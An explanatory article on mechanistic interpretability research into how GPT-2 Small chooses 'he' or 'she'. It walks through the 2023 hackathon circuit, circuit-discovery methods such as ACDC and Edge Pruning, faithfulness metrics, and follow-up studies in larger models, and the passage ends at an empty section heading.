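# How GPT-2 Small chooses "he" or "she": the gendered pronoun circuit and the work that followed

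## What did Nanda's pronoun problem ask, and what would count as an answer?

GPT-2 Small is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. After "Lina is a great friend, isn't", the natural continuation is "she". The model learned whatever procedure it uses to produce the pronoun during training, and that procedure is stored somewhere in its roughly 117 million learned numbers. Mechanistic interpretability tries to recover such procedures by examining a model's internal components and the values that pass between them. The gendered pronoun task, predicting "he" or "she" for a person named earlier in the prompt, is one of the field's small test cases.

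### The problem as posted

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, posed the problem in a long list of open questions that he published over the winter of 2022–23, mainly for people new to the field. It is number 2.11, in the part about circuits in real language models rather than toy models trained for study. In two lines, Nanda asks how a model chooses the right pronoun from "he", "she", "it" and "they", and suggests a rhetorical question as the prompt. He credits this "Lina" example to Marius Hobbhahn, another AI safety researcher.

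Volunteers log their work on the list in Jay Bailey's *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet*, which renumbers the pronoun problem as 2.12 because an earlier extension task has its own number. The only work logged for the pronoun problem is a weekend hackathon project, Chris Mathwin and Guillaume Corlouer's *Identifying a Preliminary Circuit for Predicting Gendered Pronouns in GPT-2 Small* (2023).

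Nanda graded his problems from A, a good beginner's problem that might take a few days to two weeks, to D, an ambitious project with only a rough plan. He gave the pronoun problem, number 2.11, a B. A beginner could approach it but should expect at least several weeks of work, and longer to do it well, although partial progress should come much more easily. Nanda described the grades as very rough guesses, especially the time estimates. He also starred the problems that excited him, and he did not star this one.

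The rhetorical question is a good prompt because a tag such as "isn't" at the end of a statement calls for a pronoun that agrees with the subject, and no pronoun has appeared yet. In a sentence like "Lina said she was tired, and then", a model could produce another "she" by copying the first, and a researcher would learn about copying instead of gender. In the tag question, the name is the only real clue, so the model has to get from "Lina" to "she" through associations it learned in training.

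Nanda also gave advice on which behaviours are tractable. The answer should be a single token (the unit of text that the model predicts), because the rest of a longer answer is often easy once the model has produced the start. There should be two natural answers to compare, one right and one wrong. The structure should be common in the training text, and the task should be roughly algorithmic. "He" and "she" are single tokens and natural alternatives, and pronouns that refer back to a named person are common in ordinary English prose. The task fits the last criterion less well. "Find the subject, determine its gender, output the matching pronoun" resembles an algorithm, but the middle step is a lookup among thousands of learned associations that no short rule could replace. The two-answer format also covers only two of the four pronouns that Nanda listed.

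Nanda's larger aim was to collect examples of well-understood circuits in language models. He counted maybe three published ones and wanted at least 20, as a step towards reverse engineering the most advanced models. In July 2024 he marked his list of problems as fairly out of date and stopped recommending it.

### The parts of GPT-2 Small

The model splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token occupies a position. "Isn't" becomes two tokens, "isn" and "'t", so in the Lina prompt the model predicts "she" at the position of "'t". To use information about Lina in that prediction, the model has to move it there from several positions earlier.

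At every position the model maintains a long vector of numbers, which researchers call the residual stream. It begins as an encoding of the token and its place in the prompt. Twelve layers then update it in turn, each by addition:

new stream = old stream + outputs of the layer's attention heads + output of the layer's MLP

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are called logits, and a standard formula turns them into probabilities.

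Each layer has 12 attention heads, which move information from one position to another. The receiving position has a query, and each position that might send information has a key and a value. The match between query and key determines how much the head attends to each sender, and the head then moves the sender's value to the receiving position. Researchers label heads by layer and number, counting from zero, so 10.9 is head 9 in layer 10.

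The multilayer perceptron (MLP) in each layer processes each position without access to the others. It can combine information in ways that simple addition cannot, such as responding to "cream" only when "ice" came just before. A natural first guess about pronouns is therefore that MLPs help turn a name into a gender and heads carry the result to the end of the prompt.

Every component adds its output to the shared stream, so each one can in principle influence every later one. These potential connections are the model's edges. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 of them in GPT-2 Small. A circuit is a small subgraph of these components and edges that accounts for one behaviour.

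To find out which edges matter, researchers compare a clean prompt, which shows the behaviour, with a corrupted prompt, which is as similar as possible but removes or reverses the information under study. For verb agreement, Hanna and colleagues pair "The keys on the cabinet" with "The key on the cabinet". In patching, researchers run the model on the clean prompt but replace a chosen activation, one of the model's internal values, with its counterpart from the corrupted run. If replacing the signal on a single edge weakens the preference for "she", that edge carried relevant information. To test a whole circuit, researchers corrupt every edge except the circuit's own. If the preference remains, the circuit is enough to produce it.

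The choice of corrupted prompt largely defines the task, as Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. If the corrupted version of the Lina prompt begins with "That person", the baseline that Mathwin and Corlouer chose, patching will flag the parts of the model that respond to Lina's gender, but also any that respond to the presence of a name. One of the hackathon's judges remarked that a name of the opposite gender would have controlled for this. With a man's name in Lina's place, both prompts contain a name and call for a pronoun, and they differ mostly in gender.

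### The indirect object circuit as a standard

Nanda's standard for a finished answer was a circuit, also in GPT-2 Small, that Wang, Variengien and colleagues described in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). Their prompts introduce two people, such as Mary and John on a trip to a shop, and end with "John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object. Working backwards from the output, they identified 26 attention heads and sorted them into seven classes by function. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others pass that information on and steer attention away from "John", and the name mover heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. The researchers tested these roles separately. For example, when they passed names through a name mover's weights, the same name was among the top five predictions over 95% of the time, compared with less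 than 20% for an average head.

They measured the behaviour with the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the wrong one. For the Lina prompt this would be

logit difference = logit("she") − logit("he")

The logit difference is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so a value of 2 means that "she" is about 7.4 times as probable as "he" under the model. The logit difference doesn't measure the probability of any other word, so a model could have a large one and still put most of its probability on a third word.

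On the indirect object task, the full model's logit difference averaged 3.56. To test faithfulness, Wang and colleagues replaced everything outside the circuit with average activations from sentences about three unrelated names. The circuit's logit difference was 0.46 lower than the full model's, so it kept 87% of the model's performance. They had good reason to test further, because when they disabled all the name movers at once, backup heads that had been mostly inactive took over and the logit difference dropped by only 5%.

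They therefore added a test of completeness, which requires the circuit and the full model to still perform alike when the same heads are removed from both. This held when they removed heads at random or a whole class at a time. But the best-known circuit in the field failed the hardest version of the test, as its discoverers reported. A targeted search found sets of heads whose removal left a gap of as much as 3.09, nearly the size of the original effect. They also tested minimality, which requires every head in the circuit to contribute. Each one did, though sometimes by as little as 1% of the full logit difference.

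The pronoun problem is harder in one respect, because "she" appears nowhere in the Lina sentence, whereas the model only has to copy "Mary" from the prompt. Wang and colleagues could leave the MLPs out of their account, although they found that the model cannot do the task when all the MLPs after the first are disabled. An account of pronouns that left out the MLPs might well miss the step where the model links a name to a gender.

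### Putting a number on faithfulness

Later work usually corrects the faithfulness score for what the corrupted prompt would give anyway. In the version that Hanna and colleagues use,

faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

where m is the circuit's logit difference, b is the full model's on clean prompts and b′ is the full model's on corrupted prompts. A score of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 means that it matches the full model.

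Here is an example with invented numbers. After the Lina prompt, GPT-2 Small scores "she" 3.0 above "he". With a man's name in place of "Lina", it scores "she" 2.0 below "he", so the baseline is −2.0. A researcher runs the Lina prompt with everything outside a candidate circuit corrupted and gets 2.5. The faithfulness is (2.5 + 2.0) / (3.0 + 2.0), or 0.9. Wang and colleagues' method would divide 2.5 by 3.0 and give the same circuit 0.83. A circuit with no preference between the pronouns, a logit difference of 0, would still score 0.4 on the corrected measure, so a middling score is weaker evidence than it looks when the baseline is a name of the opposite gender.

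Scores can also exceed 1. The indirect object circuit includes heads that push against the correct answer, and a circuit without them could outperform the full model. Mueller and colleagues observe that researchers have used "faithfulness" both for finding parts that help with a task and for matching the model, including its flaws. Nanda asked how the model chooses the pronoun, so a circuit that scores 1.3 is as far off as one that scores 0.7.

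A faithfulness score means little unless we know how it was measured, and scores from different methods are hard to compare. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) reran the test on the indirect object circuit with small changes to the method. Corrupting edges instead of whole components raised the score substantially, and the variant closest to Wang and colleagues' hypothesis had a median well over 100%. Using activations from individual corrupted prompts instead of averages tended to lower the score. Scores also varied widely from prompt to prompt, so a good average can hide many poor fits.

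A stricter check is whether the circuit reproduces the model's mistakes. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, scored the same 26-head circuit at 0.956 and found that it agreed with GPT-2 Small on 99.5% of the prompts the model gets right. On the prompts the model gets wrong, the circuit gave the same wrong answer only 15.2% of the time. It gave the correct answer on the rest, and so failed to explain the model's behavior there. In a follow-up on new prompts, restoring omitted heads at selected positions raised the share of errors the circuit reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1%, with almost no loss of agreement on the prompts the model gets right. The average score had given little indication that the circuit was missing these influences.

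Even a circuit that passes every test may not be the only one that does. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for circuits that solve the indirect object task, penalising any overlap with those already found. The search produced two, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that each chose the right name every time. They shared only 96 edges, about 4% of all the edges in the pair, which is close to what chance would produce. The researchers tested the circuits by setting unused edges to zero and counting correct choices, a looser standard than matching the model's logit differences. Still, the result undercuts any claim that one successful search has found *the* circuit for a behaviour.

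### What a full answer would contain

A full answer to problem 2.11 would list the heads, MLPs and edges involved and state what each component computes, with an experiment to test each claim. A diagram of important edges is a good start, but it doesn't show where the model identifies "Lina" as female or in what form that information reaches the last position.

The answer would also need evidence that nothing important is missing. At minimum, the circuit should have high faithfulness on prompts that weren't used to find it. It should also keep matching the model when researchers disable parts of both, since backup heads may exist here too. Finally, it should reproduce the model's mistakes, so if GPT-2 Small predicts "he" for some uncommon woman's name, the circuit should too.

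The problem as posted also includes "it" and "they", which call for different experiments. "It" requires the model to separate people from things, as in "The film is great, isn't". "They" is awkward in the suggested format because English speakers say "aren't they" and hardly ever "isn't they", even of one person, so the verb would reveal much of the answer. To compare all the pronouns, a researcher would need more than one logit difference and a prompt that leaves every pronoun possible.

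## How does GPT-2 Small get from a name to "he" or "she"?

In GPT-2 Small, the gender of a name seems to reach the pronoun in two steps. Attention heads first copy it from the name to the word "is", and later heads copy it from "is" to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word. Much of the computation along the way happens in MLPs. Mathwin and Corlouer identified the outline of this route at a weekend hackathon in January 2023. They called the circuit preliminary and said that the algorithm behind it needed further study.

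They searched with an early version of ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), an algorithm that Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues later published in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). That paper returns to the pronoun task as an example of new research done with ACDC, and traces the route from name to pronoun component by component.

### The prompts

Every prompt had the form "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't", with other names in place of Dave. For the corrupted version, Mathwin and Corlouer used "That person is a really great friend, isn't", from which the model can't infer a gender. "So Dave" and "That person" are two tokens each, so the prompts line up and a researcher can replace the activations at "is" in one with those at "is" in the other.

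The prompts are also identical from "is" onwards. GPT-2's heads can only move information from earlier positions to later ones, so any difference between the two runs' activations at "is" must come from the subject of the sentence.

It is unclear how many prompts the project used. Conmy and colleagues worked with 100 examples from it, but Bhaskar and colleagues, who later studied the same task, put the original number at five. They may have been counting different things. Either way, a circuit found on a single sentence pattern might not be the one the model uses for pronouns elsewhere.

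Mathwin and Corlouer also divided the model by token position. Conmy and colleagues ran a version of this on sentences like "So Sarah is a really nice person, isn't". It gave the name, "is", "person", "isn" and "'t" each their own copy of every component, and put the remaining tokens in one shared group. The circuit could therefore include a head at "is" but leave out the same head at "person". This version also split each head into its query, key and value.

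This was an unusual choice. Two years later, *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) still described a gap in existing methods, which treat a component as equally relevant at every position. A search of that kind could have flagged the same heads and MLPs here, but it would have missed the stop at "is".

### How ACDC finds a circuit

ACDC starts with the model's whole graph of components and edges and works backwards from the output. At each component, it tests the incoming edges one at a time, replacing each edge's signal with the signal from the corrupted prompt and measuring how much worse the model's predictions get. If the predictions worsen by less than a threshold, ACDC deletes the edge permanently. Otherwise it restores the edge. The remaining edges form the circuit.

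In symbols, if G is the full model and H is the circuit so far, ACDC deletes an edge when

D(G‖H without the edge) − D(G‖H) < τ

Here D is the KL divergence, which measures how much one set of predicted probabilities differs from another, and τ (tau) is the threshold.

The size of the circuit depends heavily on τ, which the researcher chooses. Conmy and colleagues show this with a small model that completes Python documentation and has 1,377 edges. With τ at 0.095, ACDC kept 34 edges, and the circuit's predictions had a divergence of 1.2 from the full model's. With τ at 0.005, it kept 258 edges, and the divergence fell to 0.33. A lower threshold gives a closer match but a graph that is harder to read, and neither circuit is the correct one. For the pronoun task, Conmy and colleagues set τ to 0.05.

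The order in which ACDC tests edges can also affect which edges it keeps. Suppose two edges carry the same information. Deleting the first does little harm because the second still carries the signal, but then deleting the second does a lot. ACDC therefore keeps whichever edge it tests last, and the finished graph doesn't show that the other could have been kept instead.

### From the name to "is"

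Head 0.4 and MLP 0 process the name in the model's first layer. MLPs 3 and 5 then process it further at the same token position, and each has several edges in the circuit. This fits the guess that MLPs look up the gender associated with a name. But ACDC only shows that these connections matter, not which MLP does the lookup or whether all three contribute to it.

Heads 4.3 and 6.0 attend from "is" back to the name and carry the result to "is". Conmy and colleagues found that this step uses both key-composition and value-composition. In key-composition, an earlier component's output at a position changes how strongly a later head attends to that position. In value-composition, it changes the information the head copies from there. The early layers therefore help heads 4.3 and 6.0 find the name and also supply the information they copy. Both heads can use MLP 3's output, but only head 6.0 can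 use MLP 5's, because MLP 5 comes after head 4.3.

The information reaches MLP 7 at "is". MLP 7 has more incoming edges than any other component in the circuit, which suggests that several streams of information meet there, though the number of edges doesn't measure their strength. What MLP 7 does with this information is unknown.

### From "is" to the pronoun

At the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the pronoun, heads 9.7 and 10.9 attend back to "is" and use value-composition to move what earlier components wrote there to the final position. MLPs 10 and 11, which run after both heads, have the largest direct effect on the output, meaning the effect their own output has directly, not through later components. They could be turning a general signal for "female" into a higher score for "she", though the graph alone doesn't establish that.

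Conmy and colleagues checked the route in two ways. First, they looked at attention patterns in the unpatched model. Heads 4.3 and 6.0 attended to the name, and heads 9.7 and 10.9 attended to "is", as the circuit implies. Second, they used path patching, which replaces the signal along one chosen route and leaves the rest of the model alone. The results supported the connections that ACDC had found. Path patching is the more informative check because a head can attend to a word without moving anything useful from it. Neither check shows what form the gender information takes as it travels.

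### Why the stop at "is" was interesting

The model keeps information at "is", even though the word has no gender and nothing in the prompt requires it. In a simpler design, the last position would attend directly to the name. A saliency map, a common tool that highlights the input words with the most influence on an output, would have highlighted only "Dave". Conmy and colleagues give MLP 7 at "is" as an example of something that such tools can't find, because it lies between the input and the output.

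They also describe it as early evidence of the "summarization motif", which Tigges and colleagues named in 2023 while studying how language models represent sentiment. In this pattern, a model collects information about a stretch of text at a later token with little meaning of its own, such as a comma, and then reads it from there. In the pronoun prompts, "is" would hold a summary of the subject. The comparison is reasonable, but the evidence comes from one word in one sentence pattern. Before calling this a general behavior of the model, one would want to see the same result in sentences where the subject and verb are further apart.

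The pronoun circuit has little in common with the indirect object circuit described earlier. Of the five heads on the route, only 9.7 is among that circuit's 26, where it is one of the backup heads. Five heads picked at random from the model's 144 would include about one of those 26 on average, so the overlap is no more than chance would predict. A bigger difference is that, compared with the indirect object task, MLPs matter more than heads for pronouns, as expected when the answer isn't in the prompt.

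### How much the circuit explains

Mathwin and Corlouer reported that their circuit reached 65% of the full model's performance with 5% of the model's (head, position) pairs, where each pair is one attention head at one token position. They also found a smaller circuit, and another that outscored the full model.

The 65% is a respectable result for a weekend's work, but it leaves about a third of the behaviour unexplained. The 5% covers only attention heads, so it is weak evidence of how compact the whole circuit is, given how much the MLPs matter in this task.

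A circuit outscored the model, which is a warning sign because leaving out parts of the model can raise the score. The pronoun project originally used a variant of the logit difference as its metric. Suppose that some parts of the model together add 4.0 to this difference and others subtract 1.0, so that the full model scores 3.0. A circuit without the second group scores 4.0, even though it leaves out something that the model does.

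A search that tries to maximise the logit difference will produce such circuits almost automatically. Conmy and colleagues give the deletion rule for this version of ACDC, where F is the logit difference:

F(H) − F(H without the edge) < τ

If an edge works against the right answer, deleting it raises F, which makes the left side negative. The edge then falls below any positive threshold, so ACDC removes it.

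Conmy and colleagues found an extreme case when they used another search method on the indirect object task. Optimising for a large logit difference produced circuits that scored as high as 20.0, while the known circuit scored about 3. A difference of 20 makes the right name hundreds of millions of times as probable as the wrong one. The full model never makes the right name that much more probable, and the circuits didn't resemble the known one.

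Conmy and colleagues tried to fix this by rewarding a circuit for matching the model's logit difference instead of exceeding it, but they found this unstable. During a run, the circuit's score could drift above the model's, and ACDC would then remove useful components to bring it back down. ACDC could keep a component in one run and remove it in another.

They recommend the KL divergence instead. It compares the two sets of predictions over the whole vocabulary:

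D(G‖H) = Σ p(word) × ln[p(word) / q(word)]

where p is the probability under the full model and q the probability under the circuit. It is zero when the two agree exactly and positive otherwise, so no circuit can beat the model.

Here is an example with invented numbers. After a woman's name, the full model gives "she" a probability of 0.60, "he" 0.03 and everything else 0.37. A circuit gives them 0.90, 0.001 and 0.099. The circuit scores much better than the model on logit difference, 6.8 against 3.0. But its KL divergence from the model is about 0.35, if we treat "everything else" as a single word, because the circuit is too confident.

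Conmy and colleagues call KL divergence the least flawed of the metrics they tried. On the indirect object task, ACDC with this metric found the heads that make the right answer less likely, but only at a threshold so low that the circuit had 443 edges and included many heads that earlier research had not identified.

### Nanda's comments as judge

In the hackathon, the project ranked first for mechanistic interpretability and eighth for novelty, based on seven ratings, and second in the judge's choice. Nanda, who made the final decision, called it "solid work, well executed" and thought its discussion of how much the threshold matters was an important contribution.

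Nanda had ties to the project, so his comments aren't an outside review. The project used his exploratory analysis tools, which come from a tutorial for TransformerLens, the software library he wrote for this kind of research. Later citations, including the one in Conmy and colleagues' paper, also list him as a co-author, along with Esben Kran and Fazl Barez. This may have been a formality, since a report on number sequences by Mikhail L, Nanda and colleagues lists the same three people after its main author. His comments are still useful, mainly because he was specific about what he doubted.

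He thought the 5% figure made the circuit look more selective than it was. Most words in the prompt probably have no bearing on the pronoun, so most (head, position) pairs are easy to rule out. For example, "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't" has ten tokens, which makes 1,440 pairs, and 5% of those is 72. If only the name, "is" and "'t" matter, there are 432 relevant pairs, and the same 72 make up about 17% of them.

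One of the connections also surprised Nanda. Mathwin and Corlouer had reported that information passes from the name to "is" through values, and that "is" then affects "'t" through keys, so what the model stores at "is" influences whether the last position attends there. It isn't obvious why a gender signal would do that, because the last position needs to read "is" whether the subject is Dave or Sarah. Nanda wondered whether some kind of grammatical circuit was involved. He suggested looking at the attention patterns on both sets of prompts and at how patching the keys changes them.

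His main objection could also explain this result. He suspected that much of the circuit detects that the sentence contains a name and that a pronoun comes next, and then attends to the name. Only the rest would look up the name's gender and turn it into a pronoun. That is why he would have replaced "That person" with a name of the opposite gender.

Suppose the model scores "she" 3.0 above "he" after "So Sarah is a really great friend, isn't". One component signals that the subject is a name, which helps later heads find it, and another signals the gender. The table gives invented scores for patching each component with its activation from another prompt.

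| Patched component | Activation from "That person" | Activation from "So Dave" |
|---|---|---|
| Signals that there is a name | 3.0 falls to 1.0 | stays at 3.0 |
| Signals the gender | 3.0 falls to 0 | 3.0 falls to −3.0 |

With "That person", both components look important. With "Dave", only the gender component stands out. Patching it also has a larger effect, because the activation from "Dave" pushes towards "he", while the one from "That person" only fails to push towards "she".

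The same test would help with the key connection. If the keys at "is" only direct the last position's attention, they should be nearly the same for Sarah and Dave, and the connection should drop out of the circuit. If the connection stays, gender affects where the model attends as well as what it copies, which would need a different explanation.

Using an opposite-gender name for comparison hides the components that find the name, which the model also needs to choose a pronoun. Running both comparisons would show which components find the name and which process its gender. Mathwin and Corlouer only had time for one comparison, and later studies of the task mostly used the other.

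## Did the result hold up with other methods and other models?

Since 2023, researchers have used Mathwin and Corlouer's prompts mainly to compare methods for finding circuits. In these comparisons, a method does well if it finds a small circuit whose predictions match the full model's. Two methods can score well while finding different components, so a good score doesn't confirm that gender travels from the name to "is" and then to the pronoun. But some later papers list the components they found. Two of these lists overlap with the 2023 circuit, though neither paper was designed to test that circuit.

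### New searches in GPT-2 Small

ACDC tests edges one at a time. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, adjusted all the edges together instead. They gave each edge a number z between 0 and 1, which set the signal it carried:

signal = z × clean signal + (1 − z) × corrupted signal

An optimiser then adjusted all the z values at once to keep the circuit's KL divergence from the full model low while pushing most of the values towards 0. Finally, the researchers rounded each z to 0 or 1, and the edges at 1 formed the circuit.

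They took their sentence templates from the hackathon notebook and filled in names from the 1,000 most popular for boys and for girls in 2000. This gave them 150 prompts for the search, 150 for validation and 378 for the final test. Earlier studies had scored circuits on the same prompts they used to find them, but this one tested the circuit on new examples, though still in the same kind of sentence.

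Bhaskar and colleagues made the corrupted prompt by replacing the name with another from the data, rather than with "That person". They describe the replacement as random, but they also say that a corrupted prompt should have a different answer, which here means a name of the opposite gender. If the new name had the same gender, the corrupted signals would still favour the right pronoun, and almost any circuit would look good.

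Bhaskar and colleagues compared Edge Pruning with ACDC and with edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the importance of every edge from gradients. On pronouns, the three methods had similar KL divergences when the circuits were large, and Edge Pruning was slightly better when they were small. Its circuits also had higher logit differences and more often made the same prediction as the full model. They suspect the task is too simple to show clear differences between the methods, since the choice is only between "he" and "she".

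The smallest pronoun circuit reported kept 0.21% of the edges, or roughly 70. Its KL divergence was 0.49, its logit difference was 0.97, and it matched the model's prediction on 64% of prompts. Larger circuits did better, so about 70 edges seems to be too few.

They also repeated the search 12 times from different random starting points. The resulting circuits had almost the same scores but different edges. A typical pair shared 50–70% of the edges that appeared in at least one of the two circuits. If the two circuits are the same size, each contains about 67–82% of the other's edges. Some edges therefore seem hard to replace, while others seem interchangeable.

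Bhaskar and colleagues compared their circuits with ones found by hand for two other tasks, the indirect object task and predicting a later year, but not for the pronoun task. The indirect object circuit has become a standard reference for testing new methods, but the pronoun circuit has not.

### Which components survive

In *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) removed components instead of edges. These could be whole attention layers, single heads, MLPs or individual neurons. Their corrupted prompts reverse the correct answer, for example from "he" to "she". They also ran several earlier methods on the pronoun task, including DiscoGP, which sets removed parts to zero and so doesn't need a corrupted prompt. In the table, accuracy is the share of prompts on which the circuit ranks the right pronoun above the wrong one.

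| Method | Edges removed | Heads removed | MLPs removed | KL divergence | Logit difference | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 93.7% | 26.4% | 0% | 0.148 | 2.564 | 90.3% |
| Edge Pruning | 98.9% | 72.2% | 0% | 0.070 | 3.983 | 98.8% |
| DiscoGP | 95.8% | 13.9% | 0% | 5.090 | 5.375 | 95.2% |
| Node pruning | 94.7% | 77.8% | 75.0% | 0.337 | 4.735 | 98.4% |

Edge Pruning has the lowest KL divergence and the fewest edges. DiscoGP has the highest logit difference but matches the model's predictions far worse than the others. Conmy and colleagues described this problem with using logit difference as a target. Node pruning's results need similar caution because its training rewards a larger logit difference, up to a set margin. Its KL divergence is nearly five times Edge Pruning's.

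Node pruning is still the more useful check on the 2023 circuit because it removed all the MLPs except 0, 3 and 7. All three are on the 2023 route, which includes six of the model's 12 MLPs. Three MLPs picked at random would all fall on the route about one time in 11, so this is modest support for the earlier result. The method also kept only 555 of the 3,072 hidden neurons in MLP 7, the component whose role was unknown in 2023. Those neurons would be a reasonable place to start investigating what it does.

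Node pruning removed MLPs 10 and 11, even though they had the largest direct effect on the output in the 2023 circuit. The corrupted prompts may explain the difference, since swapping one name for another hides components that only detect a name or prepare for a pronoun. MLPs 10 and 11 might do more to signal that a pronoun comes next than to choose which one. This is only a guess. Edge Pruning and EAP both kept all 12 MLPs on the same task.

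The evidence on heads is less specific. Node pruning kept 32 of the 144 heads, spread over ten layers. Haider and colleagues list how many heads survived in each layer but not which ones, so we can't tell whether the one that survived in layer 10 is 10.9.

### Gender directions inside the heads

Two of the 2023 heads appear by number in Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), *Beyond Components*. Ahmad and colleagues looked inside each head of GPT-2 Small for separate functions. Before a head adds anything to the residual stream, it multiplies the information it has gathered by a fixed matrix. A standard technique called singular value decomposition splits that matrix into independent channels:

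output = Σ σₖ (x · uₖ) vₖ

Here x is the information the head has gathered, and the activation x · uₖ measures how strongly x engages channel k. The channel has strength σₖ and writes in the direction vₖ. This direction never changes, so a researcher can work out in advance which words it makes more likely.

To find the channels that matter, Ahmad and colleagues used data from the Edge Pruning study and added more prompts, again with corrupted versions that change the answer. With 96.8% of the usable channels removed, the model still matched the full model's prediction on 86% of pronoun prompts.

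Of the channels they kept, the strongest in head 10.9 favours words such as "she" and "her". Its activation averaged +0.65 in prompts that call for "she" and −0.27 in those that call for "he". A channel in head 9.7 favours "he" and "his", and averaged −0.45 in the "she" prompts and +0.12 in the "he" prompts. These are the two heads that carried information from "is" to the end of the prompt in the 2023 circuit.

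This is the best support so far for the last step of the route, because a different method identified the same heads. It also helps answer what form the gender information takes, which the 2023 work left open. By the time these heads write to the final position, at least some of that information directly makes particular pronouns more likely. The study doesn't test the earlier steps through heads 4.3 and 6.0, and one head it found, 11.8, isn't on the 2023 route.

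The words a channel favours aren't enough to show whether it signals the person's gender. The strongest channel in head 11.7 favours "herself" and "her", and it is more than twice as strong as the main channel in head 10.9. But its activation is nearly the same for both genders, averaging 0.76 in "he" prompts and 0.77 in "she" prompts, and the search removed it.

Ahmad and colleagues then tested whether the gender channels affect the prediction. They replaced each channel's activation with its average for the opposite gender, and in some runs also multiplied the channel's strength. The table gives the logit difference in favour of the correct pronoun.

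| Change to the gender channels | "He" prompts | "She" prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | +2.53 | +2.84 |
| Swap activations | −1.10 | +1.01 |
| Swap and double the strength | −3.82 | −1.73 |
| Swap and multiply the strength by 20 | −42.31 | −40.82 |

A logit difference of −42 makes the wrong pronoun more than a billion billion times as probable as the right one. This shows that these channels can control the choice when a researcher turns them up far enough. The model never runs them at 20 times their normal strength, so the result doesn't show how much it relies on them. Adding enough of almost any direction that favours "she" over "he" even slightly would reverse the prediction.

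The swap without amplification is better evidence. If it had fully changed the gender the model was responding to, the score should have moved by about 5.4, from +2.5 for one pronoun to +2.8 for the other. It moved by 3.6 on "he" prompts and 1.8 on "she" prompts, about two-thirds and one-third of the expected change. The swap reversed 83.5% of the model's "he" predictions but only 4.7% of its "she" predictions.

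The channels are therefore part of the mechanism but not all of it, especially for women's names. Some of the remaining effect may pass through later components. The researchers added their change to the residual stream after the last layer, so it couldn't influence MLPs 10 and 11.

### Larger models

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) studied the task in Pythia, a family of open models with copies saved throughout training. They wrote 70 prompts like "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" and corrupted them by replacing the name with one of the opposite gender. They measured performance in models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters and searched for circuits in those with up to 2.8 billion.

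The search had to be fast because it was run on every saved copy of every model, so they used EAP-IG, a version of EAP that Hanna and colleagues had introduced. Plain EAP multiplies the change in an edge's signal by a gradient, which measures how quickly the loss (the error on the task) responds to a small change. This can go wrong when the response levels off, because the gradient on the clean prompt may be close to zero even though replacing the whole signal would raise the loss a lot.

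EAP-IG instead averages the gradient over m steps between the corrupted prompt and the clean one. For an edge from component u to component v, the score is

score = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σ gᵥ(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), summed over k = 1 to m

Here zᵤ and z′ᵤ are the clean and corrupted outputs of u, x and x′ are the clean and corrupted prompts in the numerical form the model first receives, and gᵥ is the gradient of the loss at the input to v. Suppose the two outputs differ by 2, and the gradients over five steps ending at the clean prompt are 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. EAP uses only the last gradient and gives the edge a score of 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. EAP-IG uses the average gradient, 0.5, and gives the edge a score of 2 × 0.5 = 1.0.

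Every Pythia model above 70 million parameters learned the pronoun task after roughly the same amount of training. Tigges and colleagues also say that MLPs dominate the task in Pythia, with little activity in attention heads. This agrees with what Conmy and colleagues saw in GPT-2 Small.

Tigges and colleagues didn't test whether Pythia stores gender at "is", so the agreement doesn't extend to the route that gender information takes. They examined individual components only for the indirect object and later-year tasks, where earlier work had established what the important heads do. Their finding that a model can keep the same algorithm while different heads take over its steps comes from the indirect object task. Heads in different models also can't be matched by number.

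Haider and colleagues also applied node pruning to larger models and found that the circuits were laid out differently. In two Llama models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, pruning removed about 94% of the heads but only about 40% of the MLPs. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, most of the surviving heads were in layers 13 to 27 and most of the MLP activity was in layers 30 to 45. In GPT-2 Small, the surviving MLPs were all in the first eight layers, while heads survived as late as the last layer. Other models can clearly choose pronouns too, but there is little evidence that they do it through the same sequence of steps.

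### A search without corrupted prompts

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Patching* that different corrupted prompts for the same task can produce systematically different circuits. Their method avoids having to choose corrupted prompts by comparing paraphrases instead. For each task, they used 100 examples with five paraphrases each, and calculated how small changes to the model's weights would affect its performance. They averaged the results over the paraphrases, looked for patterns that recurred across examples, and ranked heads and MLPs by their share of those patterns. They used corrupted prompts only to score the rankings.

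The method works well on the indirect object task, where all of its top ten heads belong to the known circuit. In a comparison of 12 tasks in GPT-2 Small, two components that Zhang and colleagues had linked to subject-verb agreement also raised the logit difference on the pronoun task by 0.95. This fits Nanda's suggestion that a grammatical circuit might be involved, but it doesn't explain the connection that had surprised him.

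The comparison gives less support to the first step of the 2023 route. In layers 3 to 6, which include heads 4.3 and 6.0, the method found no heads that specialise in one task or a group of related tasks. Those two heads could still matter for pronouns, since the method leaves a component unlabelled if it falls short of several thresholds. The data also includes paraphrases, so "gendered pronoun task" no longer refers to one fixed sentence pattern, and results under that name aren't directly comparable with those from 2023.

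### What researchers now want from small-model circuits

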